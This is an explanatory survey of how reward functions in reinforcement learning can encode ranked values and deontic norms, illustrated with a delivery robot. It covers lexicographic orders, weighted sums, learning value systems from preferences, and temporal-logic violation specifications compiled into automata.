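# Ranked values and norms in reinforcement-learning agents: how reward functions can enforce both

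## What the method does and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward usually measures success at one task. Since about 2020, several researchers have also used rewards to make an agent respect a ranked list of values, such as safety before comfort, and a set of norms, meaning obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The agent remains free to pursue its own goal within these values and norms. A Barcelona group around Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar starts mainly from values, while a Vienna group around Neufeld and Ciabattoni starts mainly from norms.

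*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest full statement of the Barcelona method. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that learns to act on safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own goal), and that behaves differently depending on the order of the three. A simpler example for explaining the terms is a delivery robot that shares the pavement with pedestrians. Its designers rank safety first, the comfort of bystanders second and delivery third. They also give it the norm of yielding to people at crossings.

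### States, policies and expected return

At any moment the robot is in some state, which records its position, the parcel on board and whether anyone is waiting at the crossing ahead. It takes an action, such as driving on or stopping, which leads, partly by chance, to a new state and a reward. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the designers must include in the state any information about the past that the robot needs. A policy is a rule that specifies the robot's action in each state. Some policies are probabilistic and assign a probability to each action.

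To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and most researchers discount the later ones. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the expected return of a policy from a given starting state is the average, over everything chance might do, of

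r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. If γ is 0.9 and a delivery earns 10, a delivery on r₃ contributes 7.29 and one on r₅ about 5.90. Two steps spent waiting at a crossing therefore cost the robot about 1.39, and a robot with no other reward would learn not to wait. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. (The technical papers call expected return the "value" of a policy, which has nothing to do with moral values.)

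A single reward cannot represent safety and comfort separately, so multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces it with a reward vector, a list with one entry for each value, norm or goal. When the robot brushes past a pushchair on its way to the door, the entries for safety and comfort might be negative while the entry for delivery is positive. Each policy then has a list of expected returns, one per entry, so choosing the best policy requires a way to compare these lists.

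### Ranking objectives and adding them up

Two rules for comparing such lists appear throughout the literature. A lexicographic order ranks lists the way a dictionary orders words, by the first entry, then by the second only if the first entries are equal, and so on. A weighted sum multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results to give a single number. Suppose the robot can either keep to a crowded pavement or cut through a car park, which is quicker and bothers fewer people but carries slightly more risk from traffic.

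| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Delivery | Lexicographic order | Sum, weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum, weights 100, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | −0.1 | −3 | 5 | first | 1.9 | −8 |
| Car park | −0.2 | −1 | 10 | second | 8.8 | −11 |

Under the lexicographic order, the pavement ranks higher because it scores better on the first entry, safety, and the later entries are not compared. With equal weights, the car park ranks higher because its advantage of 7 in comfort and delivery outweighs a difference of 0.1 in safety. Any weight on safety above 70 restores the designers' ranking, but that threshold is specific to these two policies. If the gap in safety were 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 700, and no fixed weight is large enough for every possible gap.

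This is the intuition behind the well-known mathematical result that, in general, a single number cannot represent a lexicographic order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) connects this result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's continuity axiom, an assumption in the theory of rational choice. If outcome A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, the axiom requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If A is a punctual delivery, B a late delivery and C an injury, continuity implies that some chance of injury is small enough to be worth accepting for punctuality. Someone who puts safety strictly first would not accept any chance above zero. Hausner proved in 1954 that, without the continuity axiom, preferences that satisfy the other axioms correspond to a lexicographic comparison of vectors.

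Taken literally, the ranking therefore requires the robot to accept any delay for any reduction in expected harm, however small. A designer can still use a weighted sum, because the weights only need to give the best policy the highest score, not reproduce the rest of the order. The Barcelona group has proved that such weights exist for environments with finitely many states and actions. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) define a value system as a set of values with a total order, so that of any two values one ranks above the other. They define an ethical policy as one that is best under the lexicographic order the value system induces. "Ethical" in this sense means faithful to the designers' ranking, whether or not that ranking is a good one.

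### Values come in degrees, norms do not

Norms differ from values in their logic, which causes a problem later, when both have to be expressed as numbers. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain the difference using a list of features from the philosopher Berker. Values concern good and bad, which come in degrees and allow for a neutral middle, while norms concern right and wrong, and an action is always one or the other. For example, the robot can pass a pedestrian more or less considerately, but at a given crossing it either yields or fails to.

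Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir use a scale from −1 to 1 to measure how well an action in a given state accords with a value, where 0 means the action does not affect the value. In their formal definition, a norm labels an action in a state as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. For example, a norm can make stopping obligatory when a person is waiting at the crossing.

Norms often exist to promote values. *HAVA* (2025), a paper on weighing task reward against norm compliance, describes the traditional practice as writing norms that promote the chosen values and giving them to the agent. For example, a rule that a robot must yield at crossings promotes safety. But the robot can follow this norm without making anyone safer, such as when it stops for someone who has already waved it on.

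A list of duties cannot replace the values either, because some actions are good to do but not obligatory. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) takes up this point, which philosophers began to press in the mid-twentieth century. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory, and charity is the usual example. The robot does something similar if it pulls aside, far from any crossing, for a man carrying a mattress. Judging an action fully therefore means asking both whether it is obligatory, permitted or prohibited and how praiseworthy or blameworthy it is. On this view, norms set the minimum, and values also cover actions that are praiseworthy but not required.

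A welfarist approach treats values as sources of good that can be weighed and summed, so enough comfort for enough bystanders might make up for a small loss elsewhere. A deontic approach treats norms as rules about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and breaking one still counts as a breach whatever good comes of it. Whether an agent may ever trade values and norms against each other is disputed.

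Reinforcement learning fits the first attitude better. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a reward has a size, so it can stand for an amount of good or bad, or perhaps for a reason for or against an action, but not for rightness or wrongness. They apply those words to policies and to the actions that belong to the best policy. A designer who gives the robot −1 for failing to yield therefore adds to the norm a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Unless something else prevents it, a robot that stands to gain 1.39 by not waiting will accept the penalty.

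### Two steps from ethics to behaviour

The Barcelona papers divide the work into two steps and describe the same division in earlier ethical reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) sets out both steps. The first, reward specification, turns ethical knowledge into rewards, which are placed alongside the reward for the agent's own goal in a reward vector. The second, ethical embedding, combines the vector's entries into a single reward so that the agent learns the intended behaviour. The group uses a weighted sum, which lets any ordinary learning algorithm work with the result.

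In his doctoral thesis Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, goes through a case small enough to solve by hand. An agent finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Arriving early earns 10 and arriving late 5. Reward specification adds a second entry of +1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing. The embedding then needs a weight w on this ethical entry that makes the civil course pay better:

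5 + w > 10 − w

Any w above 2.5 will do. With w = 2 the agent would throw the rubbish and collect 8 instead of 7.

The same calculation shows why picking weights by intuition is unreliable. If the reward for arriving early were 100, w would have to exceed 47.5, even though nothing about civility had changed. Critics of weighted sums had objected that the learnt behaviour depends heavily on the scale of the agent's own rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite this objection as a reason to compute the weights and prove that they suffice. They found no earlier work using weighted sums that offered such a proof.

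All of this changes the environment, not the learning algorithm. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) instead built algorithms that take several reward functions in order of priority, without needing weights. These algorithms search for a policy that maximises the expected return on the first reward, then, among the policies that do so, for one that maximises the second, and so on down the list.

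Rodríguez Soto gives three reasons for changing the environment instead of using a multi-objective algorithm. Multi-objective algorithms are more complex than ordinary ones, they assume the agent will take the ethical rewards into account, and they assume the designer controls how the agent learns, which may not be true when third parties supply the agents. The idea of changing the environment comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that takes people's preferences as given and arranges incentives so that self-interested choices lead to a desired outcome.

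These reasons are good for a marketplace of agents built by strangers, provided the strangers train on the designer's rewards. They are weaker for the delivery robot, whose maker controls both the rewards and the learning, so only the first reason applies. Even then, the method shifts the work more than it removes it. The designer solves a multi-objective problem in advance so that the robot can face a single-objective one. The thesis adds that an agent with a multi-objective algorithm may fail to put the ethical objective first. That is true of such algorithms in general, but Skalse and colleagues designed their algorithms to respect the priority and proved that they converge.

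### Where the ideas come from

The method combines three older lines of research, including machine ethics and the study of normative multi-agent systems. Machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines, formed around a workshop in 2006 and long relied on logic and explicit moral theories. Research on normative multi-agent systems studies how rules and social expectations govern many interacting programs, including what should happen after a violation. Knoks and Slavkovik note that the norms in this field need not be moral. Researchers who apply its methods to ethics stipulate the norms, which gives them a clear test because behaviour counts as moral insofar as it complies.

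The third line of research is multi-objective reinforcement learning, where work on lexicographic objectives goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) identified three situations that call for special methods: when reducing several objectives to one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. The Barcelona group has the designer use these methods, then reduces the objectives to one once it knows which weights are safe.

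*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives some idea of how typical the approach is. The reviewers searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 and kept a few dozen of the 605 hits (they give the number as 62 in one place and 48 in another). Most of these papers changed either the reward function or the policy function, and the reviewers' table lists 22 works under the first and 8 under the second. Those that built ethics into the reward or the objective often added a second reward beside the one for the task, or constrained what the agent may do. The extra reward appears to be more common, since 13 works are listed under multi-objective learning and 3 under constrained or safe learning. The reviewers consider it established that such techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and they want researchers to turn to how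 objectives and constraints should represent ethics.

They also tried to sort the papers by moral theory, which was difficult because most authors had not stated one. They counted a paper as deontological if its method started from written norms and then optimised, and as consequentialist if it contained no explicit rules. Four of the papers came from the Barcelona group and used the rubbish-and-bin example. They classed two of these as consequentialist and two as deontological.

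## Write down the values, their ranking and the agent's own goal

In the Barcelona method, the designer first lists the values that matter where the agent will work and ranks them. The weights, the reward and the agent's behaviour all follow from that ranking, so a mistake at this step affects all three.

### What a total order requires

In formal terms, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write a value system as a pair

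VS = ⟨V, ⪰⟩

where V is a non-empty set of values and ⪰ is a total order over them. For the delivery robot, V contains safety, comfort and delivery, and the designers' order is safety ⪰ comfort ⪰ delivery.

Because the order is total, the designer has to rank every pair of values, including comfort and privacy. Two values cannot share a rank either, because a lexicographic comparison takes one entry at a time. If comfort and delivery were tied, the designer would need a rate of exchange between them, which a ranking is supposed to make unnecessary. The pair ⟨V, ⪰⟩ also doesn't record how far one value ranks above another or let the ranking vary with circumstances, so the same order applies outside a school at half past eight and in an empty street at midnight.

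### The agent's own goal as a value

The robot's job, delivering parcels, is not obviously a moral value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues turn it into one by adding a value called achievement, which stands for the agent's own goal, to the value system a society already shares. This lets a single ranking cover both the moral values and the agent's own goal. The name comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose ten basic human values include achievement. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also considered the name diligence but preferred achievement because Schwartz ties it to competence and personal success.

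There is one restriction. Because the end does not justify the means, achievement may never rank first. To see how much its position matters, suppose the robot has three ways of getting through a crowded street, with these invented expected returns:

| Behaviour | Safety | Comfort | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue behind pedestrians | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ring the bell and squeeze past | 0 | −3 | 7 |
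| Drive in the road | −2 | 0 | 10 |

Three values allow six rankings, and the restriction rules out the two that put delivery first. The other four lead to three different behaviours:

| Ranking | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Safety, comfort, delivery | Queue |
| Comfort, safety, delivery | Queue |
| Safety, delivery, comfort | Squeeze past |
| Comfort, delivery, safety | Drive in the road |

In the last row, the ranking is allowed because delivery is not first, but the robot does exactly what it would do if delivery were first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they aim to keep achievement below ethical standards such as non-maleficence (not doing harm), but their formal condition only requires that some value rank above achievement. So a designer who wants safety to come before delivery has to write that into the ranking.

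Even under a sensible ranking, the agent's own goal may have no effect on its behaviour, because a lower entry counts only between policies that tie on every higher one. In the group's car experiment, which ranked safety first, comfort second and achievement third, policies could tie on the first two because the car could reach its destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bumpy patch. The best policy scored zero on both moral values and 6 on its own goal, while a car rewarded only for arriving scored 10. But if every journey carried a small risk, staying put would always score better on safety, and a delivery robot under this ranking would never leave the depot. Moving delivery from third to second would not help. The designer has to change how safety is rewarded, so that ordinary careful driving scores zero.

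### Is the ranking too rigid?

Knoks and Slavkovik examine the Barcelona approach using metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality, prudence and other sources of "ought" have in common. They like much of the approach, which they compare with a Pac-Man agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to avoid eating ghosts. That agent learned its ethical policy from rewards that blended game points with moral penalties, and Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for classifying its behaviour as moral. The Barcelona approach avoids this problem by giving each value its own entry, which also allows several moral reasons to bear on the same action.

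They object to the total order because it fixes the relative importance of those reasons across all situations. Their example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and you can either keep the promise or save a drowning child. The child's welfare plainly matters more. But the received view in philosophy is that the order of the same two considerations can reverse in another situation. The promise matters more if it was to sit with a dying friend and the child is only about to get wet shoes, but an agent that always ranks welfare above promise-keeping would still go to the child.

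A designer can partly address this through the scoring. The ranking is fixed, but rewards can vary from state to state, so the designer can score wet shoes as zero for welfare, and the agent's choice then depends on the promise. This works when one consideration is negligible, but badly when both are serious and their importance shifts by degrees, because the designer would have to score real harms as zero.

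Another answer is to change the ranking between applications. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that bioethicists treat autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as equally important at first sight, then often give some of them priority in a particular context. Changing the ranking takes little extra computing time, because most of the time goes into finding the convex hull, the set of policies that are best under at least one choice of weights, and the hull does not depend on the ranking. In one artificial test world with seven objectives, finding the hull took nearly five hours, while selecting the top-ranked policy and finding its weights took about a hundredth of a second. Two firms running the same robot on the same streets could therefore use different rankings with almost no extra computing time. Each robot would still learn under a single ranking, though, even if it could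 encounter both the drowning child and the dying friend on the same street.

The objection therefore holds for an agent that faces many kinds of situations. It has less force for a machine with a narrow job, and a fixed order has the advantage that anyone can read it and predict roughly what the machine will do. Knoks and Slavkovik hold that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better metanormative theory can make sense of it, but they do not treat this criterion as decisive.

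### Does achievement belong in the ranking?

Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that achievement is a moral value. They place it in the domain of self-interest, which is independent of morality and can conflict with it. Schwartz's description of achievement as personal success supports them. Its place on his list is weak evidence that it is a moral value, since the list records what people prize and also includes power and hedonism. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose, from among the moral policies, the one that best serves its own goal. If achievement ranks any higher, the agent will sometimes give up a moral gain for a gain of its own. The robot that squeezes past pedestrians does this when it accepts a loss of 3 in their comfort to gain 3 in delivery.

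Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can reply that their framework allows achievement to come last, as it did in the car experiment, so the objection applies only to an option that designers need not use. But there are also reasons to use it. A delivery robot has no well-being, and Knoks and Slavkovik treat it as having self-interest only for illustration. Its goal belongs to the people who built or use it, and that goal may matter morally. If the parcel contains insulin, a patient's health depends on its arrival, and the comfort of passers-by should not come first.

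This argument supports ranking the patient's health higher, rather than achievement. The designer can add health as a separate value above comfort and leave achievement at the bottom. That seems the better design because it states openly a moral claim that "achievement" would hide. It also requires more computation, because the amount the Barcelona algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of values.

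### Weights, partial orders and orders that change

Numerical weights are the most common alternative to a ranking. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate them with a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are

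city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver says efficiency matters more than sustainability, and the city route is slightly more efficient. The driver still takes the motorway because it is much more sustainable. Many people choose this way, and a strict ranking cannot represent such choices.

Weights also depend on units. If the designer measures fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same driver with the same weights takes the city route. "Twice as important" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. A lexicographic order doesn't depend on units, because changing an entry's units never changes which of two policies scores higher on it.

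With a partial order, the designer ranks only the pairs of values that have a clear answer. Suppose safety comes first and the designer leaves comfort and delivery uncompared. Driving in the road is ruled out, but queueing and squeezing past both remain, since one is better on comfort and the other on delivery. Leaving two options uncompared differs from declaring them equal, because making one journey a second shorter would decide between exactly equal options but need not decide between incomparable ones. A partial order reflects what the designer knows more accurately, but the robot still has to move, so someone or something else must choose. Whatever rule makes that choice becomes part of the value system in practice.

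A ranking that changes with context would address the complaint about uniformity most directly. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) presents such a proposal, which builds stakeholders' value hierarchies into a vehicle's design, along with context-dependent rules for handing over control. The motivating example is a dog that runs into a suburban road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming vehicle that may make room, hit the barrier, or brake in a straight line and injure the dog.

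A ranking that changes with location is difficult for a reinforcement learner because expected return adds up rewards over a whole journey. If delivery ranks third in the school zone and second beyond it, no single ranking applies to the totals for a journey through both. The designer would have to specify how the parts combine and check that the robot does not learn to seek out streets where its own goal ranks higher.

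### Where a ranking can come from

The Barcelona algorithm needs the ranking as an input. The designer can set it directly or borrow the priorities of a profession, as in the bioethics example. It can also come from surveys and interviews with the people affected, but these take a lot of human effort and so do not scale well.

When many people have a say, their rankings have to be combined into one. *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, addresses this problem of combining individuals' value systems. Majority voting does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three equally large groups of residents rank the robot's values as follows: safety, comfort, delivery; comfort, delivery, safety; delivery, safety, comfort. Two of the three groups put safety above comfort, two put comfort above delivery, and two put delivery above safety, so the majority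 preferences form a circle instead of an order. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means that a society may have no total order even when each of its members has one.

### Learning value systems from people

Holgado-Sánchez and collaborators infer what people value from how they behave and which of two courses of action they prefer, rather than asking them for a ranking. Their model represents the meaning of a value, which they call a grounding, as a reward function that scores how well each action in each state accords with the value. A separate weight represents the value's importance. They assume that people in a given field, such as medicine, roughly agree on what values mean but differ over their weights.

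For a single person, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the two parts one after the other. Experts compare pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and indicate how much better one is than the other on a single value. A neural network then learns a reward function R under which the predicted preference for trajectory τ over τ′,

exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′)),

matches the experts' judgements. Watching good behaviour alone would not be enough. If a person always chooses a over b and c, any reward function with a on top fits the evidence, and nothing follows about b against c. With the meanings in hand, the second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. It adjusts the weights until an agent acting on them takes the same actions in the same states about as often as the person did. One of the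 two test cases is a road network from Shanghai with 714 segments, on which simulated drivers balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

A society contains many value systems, but perhaps fewer than it has members. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) therefore learn one shared set of meanings for the values and several sets of weights on them, and assign each person to a group that shares a set of weights. Their algorithm makes an initial estimate from stored comparisons. As the agent acts, the algorithm periodically shows pairs of its trajectories to randomly chosen people, who judge them on each value and overall. After each round, it moves people to the group that fits them best and updates the meanings, weights and policies.

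They tested it on simulated people in two small worlds. The firefighter world has 400 states, and its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). When a fierce fire breaks out in a building the crew knows little about, evacuating people scores well on proximity but may score badly on professionalism. The other world is the Barcelona group's car, where the values are achievement, safety and comfort. The table gives averages over ten runs. The rival is an existing algorithm that learns from preferences without forming groups, and the researchers added a grouping step to it.

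| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Match with people's overall preferences | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| The rival's match | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Match on the meaning of each value | professionalism 96.7%, proximity 95.1% | achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |
| Largest loss of weighted return | 0.17 (rival 1.24) | 1.52 (rival 1.78) |

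The advantage is clear for the firefighters and slight for the car, where comfort proved hard to learn. A version that learned only from the stored comparisons, without asking questions while the agent was acting, matched 91.5% of people's overall preferences in the firefighter world, almost as many as the rival. Yet its largest loss was 46.7, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call its policies incompetent. A model can match people's preferences on nearly every pair of examples and still produce poor policies, because a learner optimising the reward reaches behaviour that the examples did not cover.

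The full algorithm also has limits. For the firefighters, only 47.1% of the groups' weights produced policies exactly on the true front, although most came close. The true front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on every value at once. Sometimes two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

### What learned weights leave out

The simulated people all weighted their values, so the tests could not show what happens to someone who ranks them strictly. In one firefighter run, the algorithm gave a group weights of 0.998 for proximity and 0.002 for professionalism. Those weights might describe people who would never trade a life for good practice, or people who would make that trade at 499 to 1. Choices among a limited set of options cannot distinguish these groups, because they would choose differently only when offered a large enough gain in professionalism.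 By then, the agent is already acting on the weights.

A single number cannot represent a lexicographic order over policies either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this with an agent that makes two choices in a row. It takes the safe option in the first with probability p and the comfortable option in the second with probability q. If safety ranks strictly above comfort, a policy with a higher p is always better, and q only breaks ties. If each policy had a single score, then for each p the policy with q = 1 would score higher than the one with q = 0. The gaps between these pairs of scores could not overlap, so each gap would contain a fraction that lies in no other. But there are more possible values of p than there are fractions, so no such scoring exists.

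The Barcelona method only needs the best policy, p = q = 1, to score highest, so it can misrank the policies an agent reaches when learning stops short of that. With weights of 2 and 1 and no discounting, an agent that ends up at p = 0.9 and q = 1 scores 2.8, while the safer one, at p = 1 and q = 0.7, scores 2.7.

Finally, learning from people removes Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' rule that achievement, the agent's own goal, must never come first, whatever people prefer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew their simulated drivers' weights evenly from all combinations, so achievement could outweigh safety. If real drivers put arriving on time above the safety of pedestrians, the algorithm would form a group for them and train a car to match their preferences. A designer who wants to prevent that has to add the restriction by hand, and so has to decide which of people's values the agent should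 not learn.

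## Write down the norms so that a breach can be detected

Norms settle cases that a ranking of values leaves open, such as what the delivery robot must do when someone is waiting at a crossing. But an agent can learn to follow a norm only if a program can check at each step whether the agent has breached it. The Vienna group writes each norm as a formula in temporal logic, which a standard procedure then turns into a small program that does this check.

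### Kinds of norm

Logicians write O(α) for "α is obligatory" and F(α) for "α is forbidden", which is equivalent to O(¬α), an obligation that α not happen. A conditional obligation, O(α|β), makes α obligatory when β holds. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) covers the kinds of norm below, illustrated here with the delivery robot.

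| Kind of norm | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional obligation | Keep the warning light on |
| Unconditional prohibition | Never bump into anyone |
| Conditional ("punctual") obligation | Stop when someone is waiting at the crossing |
| Permission as an exception | The cycle lane is forbidden, except when roadworks close the pavement |
| Maintenance obligation | From the school gate, keep to walking pace until the end of the street |
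| Achievement obligation | After loading medicine, deliver it before noon |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | After bumping into someone, stop |

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) have the designer list conditional norms explicitly. A plain obligation follows from a listed norm once its condition holds. They explain that a conditional norm O(α|β) can't be read as the ordinary sentence "if β, then α is obligatory", because in classical logic an if–then sentence is true whenever its first part is false. On an empty street, "if someone is waiting, the robot must accelerate" would therefore be true.

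Neufeld's (2023) dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls a permission weak if it is only the absence of a contrary obligation, and strong if someone has stated it explicitly, usually as an exception. The temporal-logic papers encode permissions only as exceptions, the only form of permission that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā recognises. An agent cannot breach a permission, so a robot that is allowed to use the cycle lane during roadworks does nothing wrong by staying off it.

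Contrary-to-duty obligations have troubled logicians for decades. In the best-known example, from Forrester, you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. Neufeld distinguishes two types. In the compensatory type, the second duty makes up for breaching the first. If a shop must refund late deliveries, its delivery robot may be late as often as the shop is willing to pay the refund. In the other type, the first breach remains wrong and the second duty only keeps matters from getting worse, as when the robot stops after a collision.

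### Why temporal logic cannot state an obligation

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events. The version used here, LTLf, describes finite runs, such as one delivery round. At each step of the run certain labels are true, for example "bump" or "depot", and a formula is true or false of the whole run. Besides ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if–then), the logic has a few operators for time:

- ◦φ: φ holds at the next step.
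- ♢φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

LTLf formulas describe what happens, but an obligation concerns what ought to happen and stays in force even while the robot ignores it. No LTLf formula can therefore express an obligation faithfully. The nearest substitute is a formula that is true of the runs that comply, such as □(β → α) for the obligation O(α|β).

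The substitute fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a designer joins □¬bump and □(bump → stop) into one formula. A run without a bump satisfies the second part automatically, so the second part adds nothing. If the robot does bump into something, the whole formula is false whether or not it stops afterwards, so an agent that learns from this formula alone has no reason to stop.

Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the breach instead. Negating □(β → α) gives ♢(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some step β holds and α does not. This is a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when the agent breaches the norm. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced obligation to the claim that failure to meet it brings a sanction. Because each norm keeps its own formula, a program can tell one breach from two. A bump makes ♢bump true,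 and driving on afterwards also makes ♢(bump ∧ ¬stop) true.

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) described a way for an authority to impose temporal-logic formulas on a learning agent, which earns extra reward for satisfying them. They named it after the Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. The formulas can use features of the world that may differ from those the agent observes. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalised breaches instead, because a compliance formula is also true while nothing triggers the norm, and agents rewarded for satisfying it learned to prolong their runs.

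### Formulas for duties with and without deadlines

With δ for the deadline, the violation specifications are:

punctual: ♢(β ∧ ¬α)

maintenance: ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))

achievement: ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ))

For the school street, β is passing the gate, α is keeping to walking pace and δ is reaching the end of the street. The maintenance formula becomes true if the robot passes the gate and then exceeds walking pace before it reaches the end of the street. For the medicine, β is loading it, α is delivering it and δ is noon. The achievement formula becomes true if noon arrives and the robot has not delivered the medicine since loading it.

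The formulas also settle cases that the English wording leaves vague. The maintenance duty still applies in the step when the deadline arrives, whereas a delivery in the step when noon strikes is already late. Because ¬α U δ requires δ to occur, a run that ends at eleven contains no breach, even if the medicine is still on board. If every training run ended at eleven, the robot would never experience a breach of this norm.

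A permission is written as an exception specification, which has the same form as a violation specification. If ♢cycle_lane specifies a violation of the prohibition on the cycle lane, ♢(cycle_lane ∧ pavement_closed) specifies the exception. When both formulas become true at the same time, a reward for the exception cancels the penalty for the violation.

### From a formula to a memory

Some duties depend on things the robot can no longer observe. Take the norm that, after bumping into someone, the robot must report it before returning to the depot:

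♢(bump ∧ (¬report U depot))

The robot's position and camera images at the depot gate don't show whether it had a collision an hour earlier. The designer therefore has to add a memory to the state, and the formula determines what that memory must record.

Standard algorithms turn any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels at each step and uses a fixed table to choose its next state. This formula needs three states: "clear", "report due" and "breached".

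| Automaton is in | Labels at this step | Automaton moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | bump, without report or depot | Report due |
| Clear | bump and depot | Breached |
| Clear | any others | Clear |
| Report due | depot | Breached |
| Report due | report, without depot | Clear |
| Report due | neither | Report due |

The designer then joins the automaton to the environment. Each state of the enlarged environment is a pair, such as "report due, on the High Street". The robot has the same actions as before, its surroundings change with the same probabilities, and the automaton follows its table. An ordinary learning algorithm treats each pair as a single state, so the robot can learn to file a report on the way home when one is due and to drive straight back when none is.

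Writing out the table also shows what the norm requires. One report clears all earlier bumps. A bump inside the depot is an immediate breach, even if the robot reports it in the same step, because the deadline has already arrived. A designer who did not intend this has to change the formula or the labels.

An ordinary automaton for such a formula never leaves the "breached" state, because nothing later can undo a breach. A program that penalised the agent for being in that state would keep penalising it for one old mistake and could not register a new one. In the 2025 version, Neufeld and colleagues therefore build a reset into the enlarged environment. After a breach of a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. The robot that came home without reporting gets one penalty, and its next collision starts a new duty. A maintenance obligation is still in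 force after a breach, so the automaton returns to the state it was in just before. Four steps of speeding along the school street therefore count as four breaches.

As defined, the maintenance rule fails if the robot is already speeding when it passes the gate. The trigger and the breach then occur in the same step, so no duty applied in the state "just before", and the automaton does not detect the speeding that follows. A label that stays true along the whole street, instead of only at the gate, avoids this.

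### What the memory costs

If the environment has |S| states and the automata have n₁, n₂, …, n_N states, the enlarged environment has up to

|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N

states. With 1,000 environment states and ten norms like the reporting duty, that is 1,000 × 3¹⁰, or about 59 million. The resets reduce the number the agent can actually reach, since no automaton remains in "breached" after a step. Each reporting norm then contributes a factor of 2, for about a million states in all. A punctual obligation has only one state besides "breached", so it adds nothing to remember. The expense comes from duties that extend over time, and it still grows exponentially with their number.

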